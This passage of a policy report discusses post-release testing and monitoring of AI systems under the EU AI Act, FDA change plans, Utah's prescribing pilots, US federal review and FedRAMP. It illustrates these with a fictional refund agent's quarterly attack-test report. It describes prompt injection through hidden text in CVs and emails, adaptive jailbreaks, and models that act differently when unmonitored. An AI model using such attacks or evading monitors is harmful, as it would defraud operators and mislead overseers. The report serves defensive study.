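The postponement formally covers only the sections on classification, technical requirements and companies' duties, which don't include Articles 43, 72 and 73. But those articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. In practice, the hiring vendor can expect the whole sequence to begin on 2 December 2027.

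If the vendor lawfully sells at least one copy of its agent before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it makes a significant change to the design. This gives vendors a reason to release early and change little afterwards, even though attackers will keep improving. The exemption may not last long for agents built on rented models, because AI companies eventually retire old versions. The vendor then has to decide whether a replacement model is a significant change to the design, which is much the same problem as deciding whether it is a substantial modification.

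The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but *Article 96* in the Commission's edition of the Act sets no deadline for them. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on many practical issues that year. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming.

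The Commission was originally due to impose a common template for monitoring plans, but the European Union removed that power so that companies could adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. The monitoring plan is still compulsory, but the template due in September 2027 will be voluntary. If the template arrives on the last permitted day, the hiring vendor will have three months to use it before the rules begin.

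### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It places duties on the companies that supply them, with stricter duties for the most capable models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". Neither group of models goes through a conformity assessment for one intended purpose, so there is no assessed version against which to measure a substantial modification.

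Article 55 requires suppliers of these most capable models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Suppliers must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, as the law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies that sign it can meet these duties. They send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk and explain why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds, for example because the model's abilities have changed materially, a serious incident has occurred, or new evidence suggests that earlier tests were inadequate. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the company must complete a new risk assessment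 before releasing the change.

For their most capable models, signatories also have to update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The code also requires monitoring after release. Suitable methods include user feedback, incident forms and bug bounties. The code also calls for companies to give independent evaluators access to their models.

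These rules come closer to continuous testing than the rules for high-risk systems do. New evidence can trigger an update even if the model stays the same, whereas the hiring agent's conformity assessment remains valid when applicants discover a new attack. But the code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the Act in other ways.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model suppliers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and require companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't directly affect these powers.

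The Commission prefers to start with discussions. *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, by the digital policy project CADE, reports that the Commission expects to use formal powers when talks with a company fall short. The Commission may lack the staff to examine many models closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be an early test of its capacity.

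### Monitoring is compulsory, but a schedule of attacks is not

The Act doesn't require the hiring vendor to attack its agent at regular intervals after the sale. Article 9 requires tests before the sale and a risk management process throughout the agent's life, but it sets no schedule for new attacks. Article 15 requires the agent to withstand outsiders' attempts to manipulate it, and Article 72 requires the vendor to check that it still does. The vendor could check with monthly attacks, or it could rely on complaints and performance figures, at least until an authority decided that these were inadequate for the risks.

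A vendor that wants to know whether its agent still resists hostile CVs should therefore include attack tests in its monitoring plan. It could send the agent 300 invented CVs every month, including some that use newly discovered tricks, and run the same test before each model upgrade. Because the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, an authority could ask for the results and check whether the vendor had kept to its schedule.

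Article 55 requires adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models but sets no interval. The code adds regular updates for companies that sign it. These tests cover large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. A model can do well in them while the hiring agent built on it still ranks an applicant first because of a sentence in white text.

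## Medical AI: changes approved in advance and a prescribing pilot

Under the EU AI Act, most vendors of high-risk systems assess their own planned changes. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes before the device is sold. The FDA traditionally authorised a device in one fixed form, and the maker generally had to file a new application for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That was a poor fit for AI software, which makers expect to retrain often.

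*A decade of review in global regulation and research* traces advance approval of changes to a 2019 FDA discussion paper. The maker describes a range of future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them with the device. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance two years later. Baumhardt (2025) writes in *Small Change* that the final version covers AI in general, not just machine learning, but otherwise stays close to the draft.

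### The three parts of a plan

The FDA calls such a document a predetermined change control plan. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects.

One example in the 2019 paper is an intensive care monitor that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The plan has to describe this change precisely enough for someone to test it.

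The protocol then sets out where the new training data will come from, how the maker will retrain and test the software, and how hospitals will receive the update. It sets the pass mark in advance. For example, a new version might have to detect at least 462 of 500 recorded emergencies and raise no more false alarms than the old one. A version that would detect only 90% of emergencies in the long run has about a 4% chance of reaching 462. But if the maker tries ten such versions, each on a fresh set of 500 emergencies, the chance that at least one reaches 462 is about a third. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts, or at least require the maker to record all of them.

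The impact assessment compares the monitor with and without the change. For example, fewer false alarms would let nurses respond faster to real ones, but retraining on data from large city hospitals might make the monitor work less well for patients elsewhere. The maker explains how its tests would reveal such a problem and how several planned changes might affect each other.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (how often it detects the disease in patients who have it) and specificity (how often it correctly rules out the disease in patients who don't). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The maker also had to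 check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

Holding each update to the original targets prevents small losses in overall accuracy from adding up over time, the problem CERRE raised about the EU rules. Comparing an update with the previous version gives subgroups less protection.

### Changes that still need a new application

A plan covers only the changes it describes, and those changes must keep the device within its intended use. In the FDA's example, the maker of the monitor later finds that its software can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. Even if this is an improvement, the maker has to apply again because the plan did not include this new claim.

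The maker also can't use the plan to release a version that misses the pass mark, or to lower the pass mark after seeing the results. Changing the plan generally requires a new application. Minor changes that could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as changing a button's colour, need neither a plan nor an application.

If the refund shop's agent were a medical device, a plan could cover upgrades to newer models that pass a fixed set of tests. Writing a plan for a tool nobody has thought of yet would be much harder. The FDA would have reviewed the tests and the pass mark in advance, which is stricter than an EU hiring vendor's self-assessment. But in both cases the maker runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed.

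### How many devices have plans, and what recalls show

Most AI devices still have no such plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. Only 26 of the 168 public summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity, so outsiders often can't check whether a device was tested on the groups that a later update might affect.

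Recalls give some idea of what the FDA's review misses. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes of recall were diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation (tests of how well a device works for patients). Many devices can reach the US market without a new clinical trial if they are similar enough to an older product.

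A recall can be as small as a software correction, and these figures include only faults that someone noticed. They still suggest that ordinary use quickly reveals problems that the review before sale did not. It is too early to tell whether change plans help, because at the same recall rate of about 6%, only about two of the 28 devices with plans would have been recalled, too few for a useful comparison.

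The FDA has shown more interest in how devices perform after they are sold. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift. In a September 2025 request that created no new duties, the agency also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which data to collect and what should trigger a response when performance falls.

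A 2026 rule on health records will make some of this monitoring harder. From 28 December, certified record systems will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). A hospital that wants to know whether such a tool has got worse will have to get the original figures from the supplier or measure them itself.

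### Utah's acne pilot

Utah approves a new medical use of AI for a limited time and reduces human review as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults in Utah answer questions about their health and scan their faces from five angles. The AI then chooses from a list of approved topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

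ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

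ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes the sample as monthly. To move up a stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed "hard stops" (rules that exclude minors, pregnant patients and others for whom the treatment may be unsafe) and written approval from the state. Stage 1 lasts at least four weeks and stage 2 at least eight, so stage 3 can't begin before 28 December 2026.

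The state presents the pilot as a supervised experiment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says it is not an endorsement, forbids Nolla to advertise it as one, and leaves federal law in place. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question whether the AI is a medical device that needs FDA review. If it is, a change control plan could one day govern its updates.

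### What 100 patients can show

If the AI made no mistakes with the first 100 patients, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 3%, with 95% confidence. An AI that makes a mistake with one patient in a hundred would have a 37% chance of making none with the first 100. An AI that seriously harms one patient in a thousand would have a 90% chance of seriously harming none of the first 100, and a 55% chance of seriously harming none of the first 600.

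However, Nolla needs only 95% agreement. With 95 agreements in 100 independent cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. If physicians agreed with an AI only 93% of the time, it would still reach the 95% mark in 29% of such trials. A good system could also miss the mark. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its earlier recommendations, and an AI with a true rate of exactly 96% would fall short 21% of the time. Utah's office mentions "hundreds of cases" before stage 2, which would make the result more reliable if Nolla counts several decisions per patient.

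The result is weaker still for the hard stops. If three of the first 100 applicants are pregnant and the app correctly rejects all three, the upper limit on its miss rate for pregnant applicants is 63%. The state could get much better evidence by testing the rule with several hundred invented applicants.

Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If those cases resemble the new patients, they give a much better estimate of the average error rate than another 100 can. The live stage is more useful for finding problems with the app itself, such as poor photos taken in a dark bathroom or questions that patients misunderstand.

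Utah set higher standards for some prescription renewals, where a physician has already chosen the drug, than for Nolla. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Choosing a new treatment is harder than renewing one, but a lower standard for Nolla is defensible because a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong psychiatric drug.

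The state has also changed its rules during a pilot. Doctronic, another company that renews prescriptions, could originally advance to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 in each group of medications. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of blood pressure drugs could have led to lighter review of antidepressants, even if the AI had hardly ever renewed them.

### Less review and the way back

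Stage 3 will make mistakes harder to find. A 10% sample has a 10% chance of including any one bad prescription, and a 90% chance of catching at least one only if there are 22 of them. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update raises its error rate from 2% to 5%. Physicians would review 100 prescriptions a month, so they would need about six months to collect the 590 results needed to compare the two rates. Side effects get a separate review, which helps with mistakes that patients notice but not with a cream that does nothing.

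In Utah, companies must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then has to stop prescribing on its own, and physicians review every prescription again. The state can also end an agreement at any time. This makes the permission much easier to withdraw than the certificate in Singh's theorem, provided someone notices the problem.

These triggers are all incidents and don't include a new model version. The refund shop could copy the three stages when it introduces an agent, with staff approving the first refunds and later checking only a sample. But it should return to full review after a major model update as well as after an incident, because its earlier results come from the old version.

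Utah may soon limit how far companies can reduce clinician review outside a pilot. A draft law the state published on 24 November 2026 defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician's evaluation of each output before it reaches the patient. Nonalgorithmic reports that review would not count if the clinician checked only a sample, checked outputs after patients had received them, or had too little time to judge each case. AI that acts without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, so Nolla could not continue with stage 3 indefinitely. These agreements last up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, for 12 months each time.

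### Does either scheme include deliberate attacks?

Physicians who review Nolla's prescriptions monitor ordinary use. They see the patients who sign up, most of whom presumably want the right treatment. The FDA's change plans mostly involve tests on recorded cases, which also come from ordinary patients. A maker could add an attack test to its protocol, such as requiring a new version to resist 300 manipulated scans, but none of the three parts of a plan specifically calls for one.

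Other US rules partly fill this gap. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected devices have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after the devices are sold. The FDA also recommends penetration testing before sale. Of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, 91 had public summaries that mentioned cybersecurity, but a hospital can learn little from a mention about which attacks the maker tried or how many succeeded.

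In Utah, outside auditors review the companies' decision records and "stress-test system guardrails". This could include deliberate attacks, but the state's public description gives no test interval, number of attempts or pass mark. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks new applicants about benchmarks for each stage, monitoring for adverse events and a plan for returning to an earlier stage, but doesn't ask for adversarial test results.

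The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that a third party attacked Doctronic's system in tests and found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. At that point, a clinician also still had to authorise every request. The reply is reasonable for accidental harm and for the drugs most attractive to abuse, but the assurance about typical users doesn't cover attackers, and the office didn't give the success rate of attacks involving other drugs.

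Nolla's design should limit even a successful attacker to a treatment from the approved list, much as the refund shop's payment limit caps each loss at €100. The most likely attacker may be a patient the app has rejected. A pregnant woman could reapply without mentioning the pregnancy, or a 16-year-old could use an older sister's identity. The physicians would then review a file with false answers and might well agree with the AI. If they did, the case would count towards the 95%. A tester who invented the applicant would know the answers were false and could check whether the app noticed the second attempt.

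## United States: tests before release and a report on monitoring afterwards

The FDA and the state of Utah have rules for what happens when an approved medical AI changes. The US federal government has a scheme for examining the most capable general-purpose models before release and a separate report on monitoring AI systems afterwards, but nothing connects the two.

### The review before release

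President Donald Trump signed the order behind the scheme, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It calls for a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Those partners may get the model well before the public does.

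The benchmark measures a model's cybersecurity ability. It doesn't test whether a stranger's email can trick an agent built on that model, so the refund shop would learn almost nothing about its own agent even if the government published every result.

The government finished the framework around 1 August and presented it to a few companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited sources who said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous source with knowledge of the meeting said the framework does not clearly define either condition.

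The government reportedly asked companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. This is sensible because an early version can differ a lot from the one customers get. But the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme can miss risks if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short.

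### Nineteen days without two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models that were already in use, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the public lost access to both models. Stratfor reports that on 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. Both models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

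Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently triggered the decision, which the government made without a formal testing process or agreed threshold. The strongest action the government took against a model that summer thus appears to have resulted from an outsider's discovery after release rather than from the government's own testing.

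OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to selected partners at the government's request. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner argues at length that no single step created a licence, but together the steps let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Conner also argues that other companies could hardly treat a government request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours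 lighter regulation, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and companies can legally decline the review. Still, the events of June and July support Conner's description. Anthropic could not offer its models without the government's consent, and OpenAI waited for approval before its full launch. Outsiders can't read the August framework, so it is harder to judge whether it works the same way. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the lack of published rules, court review and limits set by Congress.

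In terms of Singh's theorem, the government has shown that it can revoke permission after release, but it also needs regular evidence to know when to do so.

The shutdown also created a problem for operators. If the refund shop's agent had run on Fable 5, the shop would have had to switch to another model overnight. Running the 590 tests needed to detect a rise in mistakes from 2% to 5% would have taken 30 days at 20 tests a day, and Fable 5 returned 11 days before they would have finished. An operator that depends on one model should therefore test a replacement in advance.

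### Tests after release and 60 secret pages

The executive order doesn't require anyone to retest a model after its release. It sets no interval for retesting and doesn't list changes that should lead to a new review. CAISI can retest models under separate agreements. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements of May 2026 also allow assessments after deployment. But being allowed to retest models doesn't mean CAISI will do so regularly, and the public may not hear about the results. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) says the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments.

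The government has also refused to release the framework. The non-profit group Protect Democracy requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to many government records. The group sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two weeks later, it narrowed its request to four categories of documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

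The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The government had found 30 records with 60 pages in total and withheld all of them:

| Record | Pages |
|---|---:|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 |

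The government withheld the framework, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of its internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds. The framework may contain a rule on retests, but customers can't rely on it because they haven't seen it.

De Mooy argues that the government could publish much more without revealing its tests. For decades, US export rules have stated publicly which strengths of encryption they cover, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. It could do the same for AI and also publish how many models it reviewed each year, how long the reviews took and how they ended. This seems reasonable, since a criminal would gain little from learning that the government had reviewed eight models, while an operator could learn whether any had been reviewed twice.

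De Mooy also wants the framework to detect material changes made after a model's main training. A developer can cheaply fine-tune a model and give it abilities that the examined version lacked. Another proposal is to review whole agent systems, including their tools, data and permissions. That would bring the examination much closer to the refund shop's risks, but the government could not review every shop's system, so it would have to choose the most important ones or leave the work to operators.

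### Three bills

Congress could replace the secret framework with public rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would affect testing after release in different ways:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could find that an updated model had become easier to abuse, but the developer would not have broken a federal standard.
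- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before an advanced model's release. How much protection this gives later depends on whether an updated model counts as a new one.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could follow changes as developers make them. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which gives them a financial reason to keep testing. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

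The SAFE AI Act comes closest to continuous testing, but its evaluators would still examine the developer's model and not the instructions, tools and filters that an operator adds.

### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

The second federal approach is a report on monitoring, NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues. CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by topic. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following their references.

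The result is a map of problems that practitioners and researchers mentioned, not a measurement of how common they are. The literature search ended in June 2025, so the report, published in March 2026, covers little of the recent experience with agents. It divides monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of refunds that staff later reverse |
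| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Hidden instructions in emails |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Refusals that break consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Many shops' agents wrongly refusing the same group |

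Drift is hard to detect partly because the right answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. Some effects also take a long time to become visible. One participant said that acting on the results of monitoring changes what the monitor measures. If the refund shop corrects its agent's instructions every week, a steady error rate could mean that nothing is drifting, or that the staff are fixing new faults as fast as they appear. The shop can tell the difference only if it records its corrections as well as the errors.

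**Logs are often split between companies.** When the refund agent makes a wrong payment, the shop has the customer's email, the model provider may have the model's output, and the payment company has the transaction. Unless the three records share an identifier, nobody can easily reconstruct what happened. Privacy law and contracts can also stop companies from sharing their logs. An AI developer often doesn't know how customers use its model unless the customers report it.

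Deceptive behaviour is the only barrier Rao and colleagues list specifically under security. A model that can recognise tests may also recognise monitoring, and behave differently when detection seems unlikely. A shop that checks only refunds above €50 might miss misbehaviour in smaller ones, so it should also check a random sample of all refunds. The report cites researchers' warnings about such deception but does not measure how often it occurs in deployed models.

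Participants did not agree on who should monitor. The developer knows the model, the operator sees the customers, and an outside tester has less reason to hide bad results. Participants also asked who has to fix a problem once someone finds it. One noted that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events" and asked how to set up lasting arrangements for continuous outside evaluation. Funding is also a problem because customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring.

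The right frequency is also an open question, and participants asked whether time, events or both should determine it. A paper cited in the report raises the questions of what should trigger a re-evaluation and when testing can stop, for example after a developer withdraws a model. An operator can decide when to stop more easily than a developer can. The refund shop can stop testing an old version once no email reaches it, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

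NIST AI 800-4 sets no requirements. It contains no testing interval, pass mark or duty to report. NIST's *New Report*, the summary published with it, presents the findings as a basis for future research. Federal agencies have some continuous monitoring requirements, but these come from M-25-21, a separate memorandum from the White House budget office.

CAISI's work on agents has not filled this gap. Its 2025 hijacking evaluation showed how much new attacks can change a result, and in January 2026 CAISI asked the public for information about agent security, but neither requires a company to repeat a test. The executive order gives NIST's director only a consulting role in the review before release and doesn't mention monitoring afterwards.

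### FedRAMP: approval followed by regular evidence

The US government already connects the two stages for cloud services, meaning software and storage that federal agencies use over the internet. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has handled security approval for these services since 2011. An independent assessor normally tests a service against a list of NIST security controls. An agency can then authorise it, and other agencies can reuse the evidence.

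Under the traditional rules, the supplier has to keep sending evidence after approval. Every month, it submits the results of automated scans for software vulnerabilities, an updated inventory of its systems and a list of open weaknesses with repair dates. It has 30 days to fix a high-risk vulnerability, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low-risk one. Every year, an independent assessor tests some of the controls again, usually with a penetration test. The supplier also needed an agency's approval before making a significant change, which could delay security improvements.

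FedRAMP began a reform called 20x in March 2025. It replaces much of the written description of security measures with evidence that software can collect and check automatically. FedRAMP also introduced a new rule for significant changes, under which suppliers give notice of most changes instead of asking for permission:

| Type of change | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|
| Routine and recurring, such as ordinary maintenance | No special notice |
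| Adaptive, a limited improvement to the existing service | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative, a change that alters the service's risks | Notify agencies 30 and again 10 business days before starting, then report afterwards |

A change to a higher security category still requires a new assessment. In 2026, FedRAMP began extending the new approach from its pilots to services approved under the older rules.

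The notice rule lets suppliers update faster, but agencies may learn of a harmful update late. Suppose an agency uses a cloud-based agent to process 100 claims a day, and a new model version raises its error rate from 2% to 5%. If the supplier treats the update as adaptive, the notice can arrive two weeks after the update, when the agent has already made about 42 extra mistakes. If the supplier treats it as transformative, the agency has about six weeks to test the new version first. The supplier makes the initial classification, much as the vendor of a hiring agent does under the EU AI Act.

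FedRAMP's routine evidence also fits AI agents poorly. The monthly vulnerability scan looks for problems such as missing software updates and unsafe settings, so it can find nothing wrong even when a sentence hidden in white text would make the agent pay a false claim. The yearly penetration test could include such an attack, but a method that appears the day after the test might go untried for a year. An agency that buys an agent through FedRAMP would also need to ask for attack tests.

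## What a report of continuous testing should contain

A buyer who asks for attack test results may get a badge, a single percentage or thousands of pages of logs. The refund shop could instead write a short report every quarter, like the fictional one below. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which allow for chance variation in the results.

| Field | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
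| Configuration tested | Pinned model of 3 January, instructions version 14, €100 refund limit, mail filter on | Same |
| Differences from the live agent | Simulated payments, no outgoing mail | Same |
| Dates | 9–20 February | 11–22 May |
| Retest triggers | Every quarter, and any change to the configuration | Same; no change occurred |
| Tasks covered | Refunds and order questions in English and German | Same |
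| Attacker | Version 1; sees the agent's replies but not the filter; ten attempts per case; $500 | Version 2; same access and budget |
| Fixed set of old attacks | 6 of 300 succeeded: 2.0% (0.9–4.3%) | 5 of 300: 1.7% (0.7–3.8%) |
| Renewed attacks, first attempt | 9 of 300: 3.0% (1.6–5.6%) | 36 of 300: 12.0% (8.8–16.2%) |
| Renewed attacks, within ten attempts | 27 of 300: 9.0% (6.3–12.8%) | 93 of 300: 31.0% (26.0–36.4%) |
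| Severity of renewed attacks that succeeded | 16 low, 11 medium, 0 high | 40 low, 49 medium, 4 high |
| Time to detect a forbidden payment | Median 6 days | Median over 14 days |
| Time to repair | No repair, risk accepted | 9 days |
| Incidents in real use | 2 wrongful refunds, €140 | 3 wrongful refunds, €260 |
| Tests not completed | 20 on emailed transcripts | Same 20 |
| Genuine emails handled correctly | 490 of 500 | 489 of 500 |
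| Suspension threshold | Not reached | Reached; automatic refunds stopped for 19 days |

Low severity means the agent promised a refund but didn't pay it. Medium means it paid a forbidden refund of up to €100, and high means it disclosed another customer's data.

### What was tested, and when

If the report doesn't give the exact configuration, the shop could test its agent with the mail filter on and then run it with the filter off. Configuration can change the results a lot. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately in 60% of them without a system prompt and in 94% with the Claude app's standard prompt. A company that builds on the model without a system prompt would greatly overestimate how often it responds appropriately if it relied on the second figure.

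A report should list the tests that were not run and explain why. The shop never ran its 20 tests of emailed transcripts because the test copy of the refund agent can't send mail. If the report left them out, readers would probably assume that the feature was safe. If it lists them as not run two quarters in a row, a customer can also see that nobody has fixed the test environment. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor that treats such gaps as results. It separates confirmed findings from reproducible risks, unknowns and checks that don't apply. When it could not verify whether an agent's source documents were up to date, it reported the agent's readiness as unknown.

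Dropping runs that don't finish can also distort a success rate. Suppose that in the second quarter, another 20 renewed attacks had made the agent time out. The first-attempt success rate for all 320 attacks would be between 11.3% (if none of the 20 would have worked) and 17.5% (if all of them would have).

Readers can use the dates to tell which changes came after the test. If the shop raises its refund limit in June, the May results no longer describe the agent in use, and customers can see from the list of triggers that they should expect a new test. The list of tasks helps readers avoid applying the results to tasks that weren't tested. Results for English and German refund requests are weak evidence of how the agent handles complaints in Polish, or a photo of a damaged kettle with instructions hidden in it.

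### Did the attacker improve, or did the agent get worse?

The first-attempt success rate of renewed attacks rose from 3% to 12%, almost certainly because the attacker had learned methods published since February. The agent's configuration had not changed, and the 300 old attacks worked about as often as before. The difference between six successes and five is not meaningful, since an agent can respond differently to the same email each time. A reader who saw only the two percentages might wrongly conclude that the agent had become worse.

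Customers face a higher risk either way, because criminals can read about the same methods. But the cause affects the remedy. If a new model version had weakened the agent, the shop could go back to the old one. Going back doesn't help against a better attacker, so the shop needs a new defence.

This reasoning depends on the attacker having the same access and budget in both quarters. If the shop had also doubled the number of attempts or shown the attacker the filter's rules, nobody could tell how much of the increase came from better methods. A shop that wants to give its attacker more help should test under both the old and new conditions.

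If both the agent and the attacker change, the fixed set isn't enough. Suppose the shop had also switched to a new model in April and kept the old one available. It could then try each quarter's attacks on each version:

| | First-quarter attacks | Second-quarter attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old agent | 3% | 8% |
| New agent | 2% | 12% |

The new model appears slightly safer than the old one against the old attacks, but it does worse against the new attacks. ANGLER found a similar pattern in two generations of Claude Sonnet. The total increase of nine percentage points can be divided between the new attacks and the new model in more than one way. Measured on the old agent, the new attacks account for five points and the new model for four. Measured on the new agent, the new attacks account for ten points, and the model change reduces the total by one. The shop should therefore publish all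 four numbers.

Even this comparison can be unfair if the attacker developed its second-quarter attacks against the new agent, because those attacks fit that agent best. A fairer test would let the same attacker adapt to each version separately, with the same budget.

A fixed set can also give falsely reassuring results for a long time. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tried to jailbreak two leading models with static attacks such as coded text and role-play. At most 0.2% of the roughly 50,000 attempts per model succeeded. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, and these usually took only one or two rewrites. If prompt injection follows the same pattern, ten attempts per case would be enough to find many weaknesses, and a shop that used only static attacks would miss most of them.

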